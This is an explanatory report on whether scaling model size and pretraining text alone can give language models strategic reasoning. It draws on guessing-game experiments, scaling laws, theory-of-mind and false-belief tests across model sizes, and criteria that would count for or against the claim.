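# Can larger models and more training data alone give general-purpose language models strategic reasoning?

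## What strategic reasoning is, and what "scaling alone" means

Strategic reasoning is the skill of choosing well when the result also depends on what others choose. Poker players, bidders at an auction and governments in a border dispute all need it, but a person doing a crossword alone does not. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now negotiate, play games and give advice in such situations, so whether they have this skill and where it comes from now matter in practice. For several years, the most dependable way to improve these programs was to make them larger and train them on more text. Researchers disagree about whether greater size and more text alone can produce strategic reasoning, or whether a model also needs something else, such as practice with a reward for winning or time to work through a position before it answers.

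### Three abilities

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) defines strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting what others will do and adapting to it. This involves at least three abilities: working out what another player wants and believes, which psychologists call theory of mind; predicting what she will do; and adjusting one's own strategy to fit that prediction, then revising it as the game goes on.

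A bargaining game shows how modeling intentions, predicting and adjusting fit together. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) uses one in which two players divide a pile of hats, books and balls. Each player has her own values for the items and does not know the other's. Suppose one player notices that her partner keeps giving up balls to keep the books. She infers that he intends to hold on to the books because he values them highly, predicts that he will reject any offer that takes them away, and adjusts by asking for the hats and balls instead.

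People often have one of these abilities and lack another. A negotiator may understand the other side perfectly and still make the offer she prepared the night before. A shopkeeper may use last year's sales to predict what customers will buy without knowing why they buy it. An experiment that tests only one ability therefore doesn't show whether a model has the others, and most experiments on language models test only one or two.

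### Guessing two-thirds of the average

A simple game from economics distinguishes the abilities. The players each name a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

If a player knew that the others would average 50, she should name about 33, since that is two-thirds of 50. This would be her best response: the action that pays most given what the other players do, or what she expects them to do. (Her own number pulls the average down slightly. In a group of eleven the exact figure is 32.3, and the difference is small enough to ignore.)

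But the other players can do the same calculation. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) studied the game in the laboratory and described players by how many times they repeat this reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason about the others and picks a number at random, or one that stands out, so the average level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and names 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and names 22.2. Levels 3 and 4 name 14.8 and 9.9, and in general a level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows but never reaches it. Economists call this level-k reasoning and use k as a measure of strategic depth.

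Assuming that everyone else reasons exactly one level down is a little artificial, so a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, lets a player expect a mixture of shallower reasoners. In an example from Kader and Lee, a player at the second step expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She therefore expects an average of 40, and her best reply is 26.7 instead of 22.2.

The loop ends at 0. If everybody names 0, two-thirds of the average is also 0, and nobody can do better by naming another number. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Everybody naming 0 is the only one in this game. If anyone names a number above 0, two-thirds of the average is lower than the highest number named, so whoever named the highest would have a better chance by going lower. This remains true until everyone names 0.

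Game theory's answer is therefore 0, but that answer loses against ordinary people. Nagel had 67 students play the game in four sessions. Their first numbers averaged 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. Nobody chose 0, and a player who did would have been further from the target than anyone who chose a number from 1 to 48. The players who reasoned two steps and chose about 22 came close to the target.

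Newspaper and magazine readers, who had more time to think than the students, chose lower numbers on average, but still well above 0. In 1997 the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* ran the game as a contest and gave readers a week or two to enter. The *Financial Times* offered a pair of club-class flights to New York or Chicago as its prize. About 7,900 people entered the three contests. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) reports averages of 18.9 for the *Financial Times*, 25.5 for *Expansión* and 22.1 for *Spektrum*, with winning numbers of 13, 16.99 and 14.7 respectively.

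The entrants' comments are more informative than the averages. Nagel and colleagues took 50 comments from German readers who had worked out the equilibrium. Of these readers, 21 chose a number between 0 and 1 and lost. The other 29 chose higher numbers, but most did not go high enough. Another 21 entrants ran the contest in advance among friends, relatives or school classes to see what people would do. Half of them chose numbers between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning numbers, compared with 14% of entrants overall.

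A player can find the equilibrium by reasoning carefully from the rules, but predicting opponents requires knowledge of those opponents. A language model that answers 0 may have worked out the equilibrium or repeated it from a textbook. Either way, the answer isn't evidence that the model can predict what a group of people will say.

Adjusting to earlier results is also a separate matter. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In one session the median number fell from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. Nagel found little sign that the players were reasoning more deeply as the rounds went on. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common choice stayed at about two steps throughout. Players who had gone too high relative to the last average usually went relatively lower the next time, and those who had gone too low went relatively higher. About 73% of the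 changes fitted this rule. A player can improve a lot in a repeated game by correcting errors like this, without any theory of what the others are thinking.

Language models show a similar split between responding to a prediction and making one. Before their main experiments, Kader and Lee told six models what the other players in the guessing game would choose and asked for the best response. All six gave appropriate answers. When the models had to predict the others' choices themselves, the three with dedicated training in reasoning went at least one to two levels deeper, on average, than the three without it.

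### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model processes a huge collection of text in batches. After each one, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. It doesn't reward the model for winning or penalize it for losing. If a model learns something about bluffing, that is because the text contains people who bluff, and some grasp of bluffing helps predict what they write. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

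Everything after pretraining is post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of fine-tuning on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This difference in objective matters a good deal for strategy. Pretraining favours whatever resembles the text, and most of the people whose games and disputes appear in the text were not especially good at them. Reinforcement learning can favour a winning move even if few humans would have made it.

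A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but its answers can still get better or worse because it can write out intermediate steps before answering. A reasoning model is one that has learned in post-training to do this at length. Its thinking budget is the amount of such text it may produce. Each token takes computation to generate, so a model with a large budget may use thousands of times as much computation on a question as one that answers immediately.

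Gandhi and colleagues give an early example of how much the prompt can matter. They tested a language model on 35 small games in which two players move at the same time, asking for the best response to an opponent who does not reason about others. The model got 10 right when asked to answer immediately, and 13 when the prompt included two solved examples. When the examples also worked through the opponent's options and the value of each outcome, the model reasoned the same way before choosing and got all 35 right. Its parameters were the same throughout. Anyone who compared a small model given the first prompt with a large one given the last could therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of size.

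### What the scaling laws predict

The case for building larger models rests on measurements of loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in a text. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

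In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls smoothly as parameters and training data increase. When text is plentiful, loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. When the model is large enough, loss is proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of training tokens. Increasing only parameters or only data brings diminishing returns. They estimate that a model eight times as large needs roughly five times as much text.

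Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted results from more than 400 models to a formula that became the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee every next word. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Increasing N and D shrinks these two terms but doesn't change E. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with more computing power should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the increase into parameters.

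The original constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the error to rounding and a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. From reconstructed data they estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00, for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with the same computing budget but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Multiplying both of Chinchilla's numbers by ten would take a hundred times the computation and bring the result to 1.89. This last figure calls for some caution, because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula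 becomes less accurate the further one extrapolates it.

All of this concerns loss on text, and there is no simple way to turn it into a forecast of success in games. Loss is an average over every token, and only a small share of tokens can depend on what one person expects another to do. A model could improve at grammar and geography, and its loss could fall as much as the formula predicts, without any improvement in its bargaining. A small drop in loss can also accompany a large gain on a particular test. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is little more than 1% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Researchers still dispute whether such gains arrive gradually or all at once. Finding out how strategic skill changes with scale therefore requires testing models on strategic tasks.

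*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers typically establish scaling laws while holding everything else constant, including the architecture and the source of the training data.

### A strict and a loose reading

That condition gives "scaling alone" its strict meaning, in which only the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining text grow. The objective is still to predict the next token, and nothing else changes in how people train or use the model. In a looser sense, any increase in computation counts as scaling, including spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning or letting the model reason for an hour instead of a minute.

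Both usages are common, and they correspond to a disagreement about what to spend more money on. Shen and colleagues contrast building stronger base models from human text with learning from experience. The standard example of the second approach is AlphaZero, a program that learned games by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Language models cannot yet do without human text. An untrained model could write so many different things that it would almost never produce an answer that earns a reward, so reinforcement learning has to start from a pretrained model. In practice, then, spending on learning from experience also requires spending on pretraining, even though the two are distinct.

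The rest of this report uses the strict reading. The loose reading makes the question too easy because it includes models that have played thousands of games with a reward for winning. Such a model has been trained in strategy, so if it plays well, that is weak evidence about what size and text can do.

Researchers cannot test the strict reading directly on the leading models of late 2026, because all of them are heavily post-trained. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits the result to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. OpenAI's safety documentation describes alignment changes that ran from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens. According to *Behold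 Mythos!*, a news report from June 2026, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. If one of these models bargains better than its predecessor, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from size.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the technical document for the two Claude models, lists synthetic data among the training material. Kader and Lee think standard models built after the first reasoning models have probably picked up some of their habits, either from reasoning-based text or through direct fine-tuning. A new base model could thus learn step-by-step strategy from text that a reinforcement-trained model wrote. It would meet the strict definition, but its skill would still come partly from reinforcement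 learning.

Better tests need base models of several sizes from the same family, or models that researchers train from scratch on text they control. Comparing small and large chat models from one developer is a weaker substitute. Even if their post-training is the same, the larger model may have gained more from it, and final scores cannot separate that gain from the effect of size alone.

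## Why scale might or might not be enough, and what would refute it

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, so the case for scaling alone depends on how much a model needs to know about strategy to predict text well. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to think it needs to know quite a lot. People choose their words according to what they believe and want. A model sees only the words, but if it can infer those beliefs and goals, it will better predict what comes next. For example, a reader who notices that the seller in a negotiation needs the money by Friday can better predict the rest of the transcript.

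Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for type-A articles, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent the kind of author without being given labels, and this representation affected what it wrote.

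Real text gives similar results on a small scale. Andreas describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the writer liked the product, and could sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92% accuracy. Inferring that a poker player is bluffing is much harder than inferring that a reviewer liked a product, because the bluffer is trying to hide her intentions. Andreas calls such findings narrow slices of belief and intention, and doubts that the methods of the time would capture them fully.

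The other main argument comes from the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of research that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human expertise. Most chess researchers tried to write their understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. By analogy, a hand-built module for tracking opponents might help a language model for a while, until a larger model without one overtook it.

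Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives limited support to scaling alone. Sutton expects two methods, search and learning, to keep improving with computation, and in Go the learning came from self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Scaling alone, read strictly, excludes self-play and any added search. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a limited supply of human writing.

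### Predicting a move and choosing one

Text mostly records what people did, and seldom what would have happened if they had done something else. A poker record may show that one player bet $100 and her opponent folded, but it won't show whether he would have called a bet of $40, which she would need to know to choose between the two bets. A model can compare many hands with different bets, but players who bet small tend to hold different cards from players who bet big, so the comparison mixes the effect of the bet with that of the cards. Books and commentary help because experts discuss moves that nobody played, but a model that relies on them also learns the experts' mistakes.

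In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton made a broader version of this objection, that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The objection seems weaker for strategy than for physics, because much of what happens in a game against people is what they say or do. It is somewhat stronger when the opponent is unlike anyone in the training text, or when the model makes a move that no human would make and has to predict the reply.

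Patel answered that a model will predict the user's next remark if asked. Sutton replied that the model would not be surprised by a wrong prediction and would not change because of it. Patel thought models do change course within a conversation, for instance when they abandon a failing approach to a maths problem. They were partly talking about different kinds of change. A model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, as Sutton says, but the model can still respond to what it has just read, and that might be enough to adjust to an opponent over a few rounds.

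Pretraining doesn't reward winning, so a model gains as much from predicting a blunder as from predicting a brilliant move. As larger models get better at imitating internet text, they can also get better at imitating its errors. One example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas recounts that the larger models in the original tests were more likely to answer incorrectly than the smaller ones.

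But the model had learned to imitate several kinds of writer, and the prompt affected which kind it imitated. In the same test, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the researchers introduced the answers as the work of a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when they used a prompt full of conspiracy theories. A prompt might likewise get a model to imitate a strong negotiator instead of an average one. The model may even do somewhat better than the individuals it learned from. If most players find the right move and the rest make different mistakes, a model that always picks the most common move will avoid nearly all of the mistakes. This doesn't help in positions where most people make the same mistake.

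Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't go far beyond them in many important areas. They want systems to learn from the results of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They also cite AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go that human players went on to study. They suggest that a system trained only on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that more imitation would not correct it.

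This is a good argument that imitation has a ceiling, but an imitator might still reason strategically below it, because ordinary people can and the training text is full of examples of them. The argument therefore matters less to whether scaling alone can produce a competent negotiator than to whether it can produce a superhuman one. Patel suggested a compromise in which imitation supplies a starting point and the model learns the rest from experience, and Andreas had proposed something similar in 2022. Sutton rejected it, arguing that researchers who start from human knowledge have in practice become locked into it. Either way, the compromise relies on learning from experience, so it gives up the claim that scaling alone is enough.

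A further objection is that language models may not do enough computation to plan. Planning often means considering a move, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. Andreas notes that standard planning algorithms branch in this way and can run for as long as they need, whereas a language model does a fixed amount of work for each token. Larger models usually have more layers, so they can do more steps in sequence. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2024 paper, describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Greater size can thus make new skills possible, but a long enough plan will always need more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers can perform.

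Writing out intermediate steps gets around part of this limit, and a base model can do it without further training. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that prompts asking for a chain of steps beat ordinary prompts on maths word problems only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. An experiment that allows written reasoning therefore tests size and the use of extra computation together, and it needs to give every model the same allowance for that reasoning.

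### Keeping track of who believes what

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, argue that larger models will not acquire theory of mind from size alone, because stories seldom state who believes what and the training text therefore contains few explicit examples. They also think the task is inherently symbolic, because a reader has to keep a separate record for each character, and sometimes a record of what one character thinks another believes.

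In an example from Sclar and colleagues, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room, and Bob then moves it to a box. Bob should expect Alice to look in the basket, but when asked where Bob thinks she will look, both ChatGPT and a version of GPT-3 chose the box. Sclar and colleagues built a program, SymbolicToM, that keeps records of the characters' beliefs outside the model. For each sentence of a story, it works out which characters witnessed the event and updates only their records. To answer the question about Bob and Alice, it finds the record of what Bob thinks Alice believes, gives the model only the sentences in that record, and asks where the celery is. With SymbolicToM, GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi, a standard set of such stories, rose by 38 percentage points to 92%.

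The gain shows that GPT-3 could read the stories and was failing to keep the characters' knowledge apart. It does not show that a larger model would fail too, because the experiment did not vary model size. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives more relevant evidence on size. In its basic test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. The model must complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with 3 billion parameters either answered unreliably or tended to repeat the last colour mentioned. Three models with 7 billion parameters gave the right colour whichever painter came first.

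Steele and colleagues also found where the models store this information. They copied a small part of a model's internal state from a story with one colour into a story with another, and the answer changed to match. A separate part determined whether the model answered from the character's belief or from reality. So something that works like Sclar and colleagues' records can form inside a model without an added tracker. However, Steele and colleagues compared the two sizes within one family only for Qwen, a Chinese series, and their stories follow a few fixed templates. They also did not ask what a character would do because of a belief, which a player needs to predict.

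### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

If an ability can be missing at 3 billion parameters and present at 7 billion, the failures of current models may be weak evidence about what future models can do. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion parameters.

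A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump may instead come from how researchers score the answers. If a task requires ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole task right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
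|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy on each step rises by less than a fifth, while the chance of complete success rises more than fivefold. In the first row, a model that gets half the steps right will probably solve none of 200 such problems, so it will score the same as a model that has learned nothing. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for individual digits in addition problems, scores rose gradually with model size instead of jumping suddenly.

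This doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that some occur on multiple-choice questions, where there are no steps to multiply together. A multiple-choice score is still all-or-nothing for each question, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced it with graded measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right option. Performance on two broad knowledge tests still began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain value. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models that differed only in their random starting values fell into separate clusters on an addition task, even under a graded measure. A single training run may therefore have failed only by chance.

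*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure makes its growth look smooth. For strategy, the answer depends on whether one wants to measure results or learning. An all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of results, because a chess player who finds nine good moves and then loses her queen has usually lost the game. But it is a poor measure of learning, so researchers who want to know whether a model is improving also need a graded score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump under different measures, prompts and subsets of the test.

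### Five results that would count against scaling alone

People who think scaling alone is enough can blame almost any failure on a model that was too small, a poor prompt, or training text with too little of the right material. Each explanation is sometimes correct, but with all three available they can explain away any result, so they have to say in advance what results would count against their view.

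Suppose researchers train a family of base models with the same recipe, increase parameters and text together, and find that loss keeps falling while bargaining skill stays the same. A natural reply is that the models are still too small, and this reply has a good precedent. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and one solved example in the prompt, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of understanding what a word means in a particular sentence. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the next-token objective caused the failure. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a Google model with the same objective and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, while a 62-billion-parameter version had done much worse.

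That precedent should make anyone cautious about drawing conclusions from a plateau, but a defender of scale can't use it to explain away every plateau. She should name the model size and amount of text at which she expects improvement, the graded score that should improve, and the number of training runs she wants, given how much chance can affect results. If her forecast needs a hundred times more human writing than exists, it is no longer a practical proposal. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that developers had used most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model, or soon would.

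If a post-trained model plays far better than its own base model, size and pretraining text cannot explain the difference, because the two models share them. Defenders of scale will reply that the base model had the ability and the prompt failed to bring it out. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with worked examples in the prompt shows that this can happen. The same objection applies to many published tests, because studies of strategic behaviour have typically prompted the model with a script and no added reasoning method, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

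Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only elicits them, so the defender needs to say how much post-training she counts as elicitation. A few hundred examples that teach a model the format of an answer may well reveal an ability it already had, but that is much harder to claim about a hundred thousand games with a reward for winning. Before anyone sees the base model's score, she should also decide which prompts and worked examples would give it a fair chance.

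If a small model trained on a game beat a much larger model not trained on it, this would show that a model can play well without being large, and that the larger model's size was not enough by itself. It would leave open whether a still larger model could catch up. A defender of scale may reply that the comparison is unfair, because the small model has seen thousands of games and the large one has perhaps read a few pages about the rules. To make that reply testable, the defender should state how much text about the game the large model needs and at what size it should match the small one. But if a model needs a great deal of text about each game before it can play, it is learning games one at a time, and that ability is too narrow to call strategic reasoning. The same applies to the small model, so a fair comparison includes games that neither model has trained on.

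**Success that disappears on new variants.** A model may pass a familiar problem because its training text contained the problem or its answer, which researchers call contamination, or because a shortcut works. Steele and colleagues tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model could tell what one character in a story thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the story mentioned only one colour, which the model could copy to get the right answer, and 28% when the story mentioned two.

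Defenders often reply that the new version is harder for reasons unrelated to strategy or belief. Sclar and colleagues give an example from the ToMi stories. Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard, then goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. When the object was a hat and the container a box, 80% of people gave the official answer, that Ethan still thinks it is in the basket. When they were an apple and a pantry, only 20% did, because people assume that a pantry is in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the move. Researchers could have mistaken a model's sensible answer for a failure.

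Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over altered stories to researchers asking different questions. Some ask whether a model gives the answers people give, and others ask whether it reaches them by a similar process. A robot that raises its arm whenever it sees a red dot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition, but nobody would conclude that it recognizes itself. The claim that scale is enough doesn't require a similar process, but it does require that the skill carry over to new cases. Defenders of the claim should agree beforehand which changes to a story leave the correct answer the same, check those changes on people, and say how large a drop in the model's performance they would accept. The test items must also be new to the model. Hu and colleagues warn that developers can use published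 items to update a model, which then passes those items without having improved in general.

**A base model might never produce a good strategy, however often it answers.** A model that usually plays badly may still produce a good plan occasionally, and later training could then make that plan more common. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model finds a good plan with probability q on each attempt, it finds at least one in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. If 1,000 attempts produce no good plan, q is probably below 0.3%.

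The defender can again blame the prompt or a lack of training text about the game, so she should specify in advance the prompt, the number of attempts and what counts as a good plan. Her opponent has to be careful too, because repeated sampling can make a model look better than it is. In a game with four possible moves, random guessing finds the best one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. The test is informative only when guessing is very unlikely to succeed, as with a sequence of ten moves with four options each, which has more than a million combinations.

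### What would count in favour

The most convincing evidence for scale would be a successful forecast of how well a larger model plays. Researchers would train several base models from one family on the same mixture of text and test them on games invented after the text was collected. They would use these models' graded scores to predict how well a much larger one would play, publish the prediction, and then train the larger model. A sudden, unpredicted improvement would also be evidence for scale if it appeared again with a different prompt and in a repeat of the training run.

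The games would need controls, because larger models are also better at arithmetic and at following rules, which help in almost any game. Scores on the games should therefore improve by more than scores on problems with the same arithmetic but no opponent. The model's choices should also change when its opponents do. In the guessing game, a model that names a higher number against students than against game theorists is predicting its opponents, while a model that names the same number against both groups probably isn't.

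Scale might also contribute to strategic reasoning without being enough for it. For example, base models might improve steadily with size and still play much worse than post-trained models a tenth as large. The practical question would then be how much less further training a larger base model needs.

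## False-belief stories given to base models of different sizes

Predicting a rival's next move often requires knowing what the rival wrongly believes. Researchers have studied this one component of strategic reasoning by varying model size and training text quite directly. They use false-belief tasks, which test the ability to predict the behaviour of someone who believes something untrue.

Psychologists first used false-belief stories with children. In a story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner from the early 1980s, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, his mother moves it to a green one while he is out, and the child has to say where Maxi will look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and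 86% of those aged six to nine.

### Where David will look for the wine

In one story that researchers give to language models, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool. David didn't see her move it. He comes back for the wine, and the text stops at "David thinks the wine is in the". The right next word is "garage", because that is where he left it.

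A base model can take this test without instructions, because it only has to continue the text. Researchers read off the probability it gives to each of the two places and compare them:

log-odds = ln p(garage) − ln p(fridge)

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the log-odds is ln 3, or about 1.1. The log-odds is positive when the model gives a higher probability to the place where David left the wine, and negative when it gives a higher probability to the place where the wine is now.

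In other versions of the story, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so his belief is true and the right answer is "fridge". A model that always names the original place gets every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong, and scores 50%. The stories also vary which place they mention first and last, so repeating the most recent place doesn't help either. Half of the stories end with "thinks", and half with a phrase such as "David goes to get the wine from the", which leaves his belief unstated.

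Sean Trott and colleagues wrote 192 passages, 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, for a study published in 2023. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched for these passages in the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of a model family whose developers publish their training text. They did not find them, so those models at least cannot have memorized the answers.

### Forty-one models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the passages to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The models came from five families and had up to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were base models, and the other 21 had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

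Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that their log-odds shifted reliably towards the new location when he had seen the move. Sensitivity is weaker than accuracy, because a model whose log-odds fell from 2.0 to 0.5 when David watched would be sensitive but would still rate "garage" as more likely both times. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.5%, and its base version did as well as the instruction-tuned ones. In the earlier study, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7% answered correctly.

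Trott and colleagues fitted a regression to predict models' accuracy from the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and whether the model had instruction tuning. Only the number of parameters had a significant effect. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Together, the three predictors accounted for 44% of the variation between models.

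Extending this line to human performance gives very different estimates depending on the starting model. At 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the best model, which was 8.2 points short, would need about one tenfold increase, to roughly 140 billion parameters. The average model was 26.3 points short and would need 3.3 tenfold increases, or growth by a factor of about 1,900. The slope has a standard error of 2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 4 to 12 points per tenfold increase, which widens the range of estimates further.

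| Starting point | Growth needed at 12 points per tenfold | At 8 points | At 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, 74.5% | 5 times | 11 times | 110 times |
| Average model, 56.4% | 160 times | 1,900 times | 3.8 million times |

Neither row is a usable forecast. The best model scored highest out of 41, and some of its lead probably came from luck or from something particular about how its developers trained it. A larger model might not have either advantage. The average pools models of very different sizes, so it is unclear what to multiply by 1,900. Both rows also assume that the line stays straight beyond the largest model in the sample, although it has to flatten somewhere before 100%.

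Trott and colleagues ran seven larger models as a supplement, which allows a rough check of the slope. Going from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters is a little more than a fivefold increase, so the slope predicts a gain of about 6 points on the best model, to around 80%. The top scorer among the seven, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, reached 73.4%, and the lowest, Mixtral 8x7B, reached 57.8%. However, all seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, compared with about a third of the smaller models. Greater size seems to have made some sensitivity to beliefs more reliable without bringing the top score closer to the human one.

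The test required models to complete sentences, which might have lowered the tuned models' scores, since they have learned to answer questions instead. When Trott and colleagues rephrased the passages as questions, the average score of the 21 tuned models rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

### More text and more parameters together

Finished models from different families differ in training text and architecture as well as size. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) got closer to a controlled comparison by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. They gave the same passages to OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had processed 4 to 5 trillion tokens by the end of the main stage of pretraining. They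 also tested Pythia models, an older family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which had processed about 300 billion tokens.

Larger models did better only when they had been trained on enough text. The Pythia models stayed around chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also gained little, even though it had processed 13 times as much text as the largest Pythia. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and not until near the end of the main training stage. By then they had processed orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

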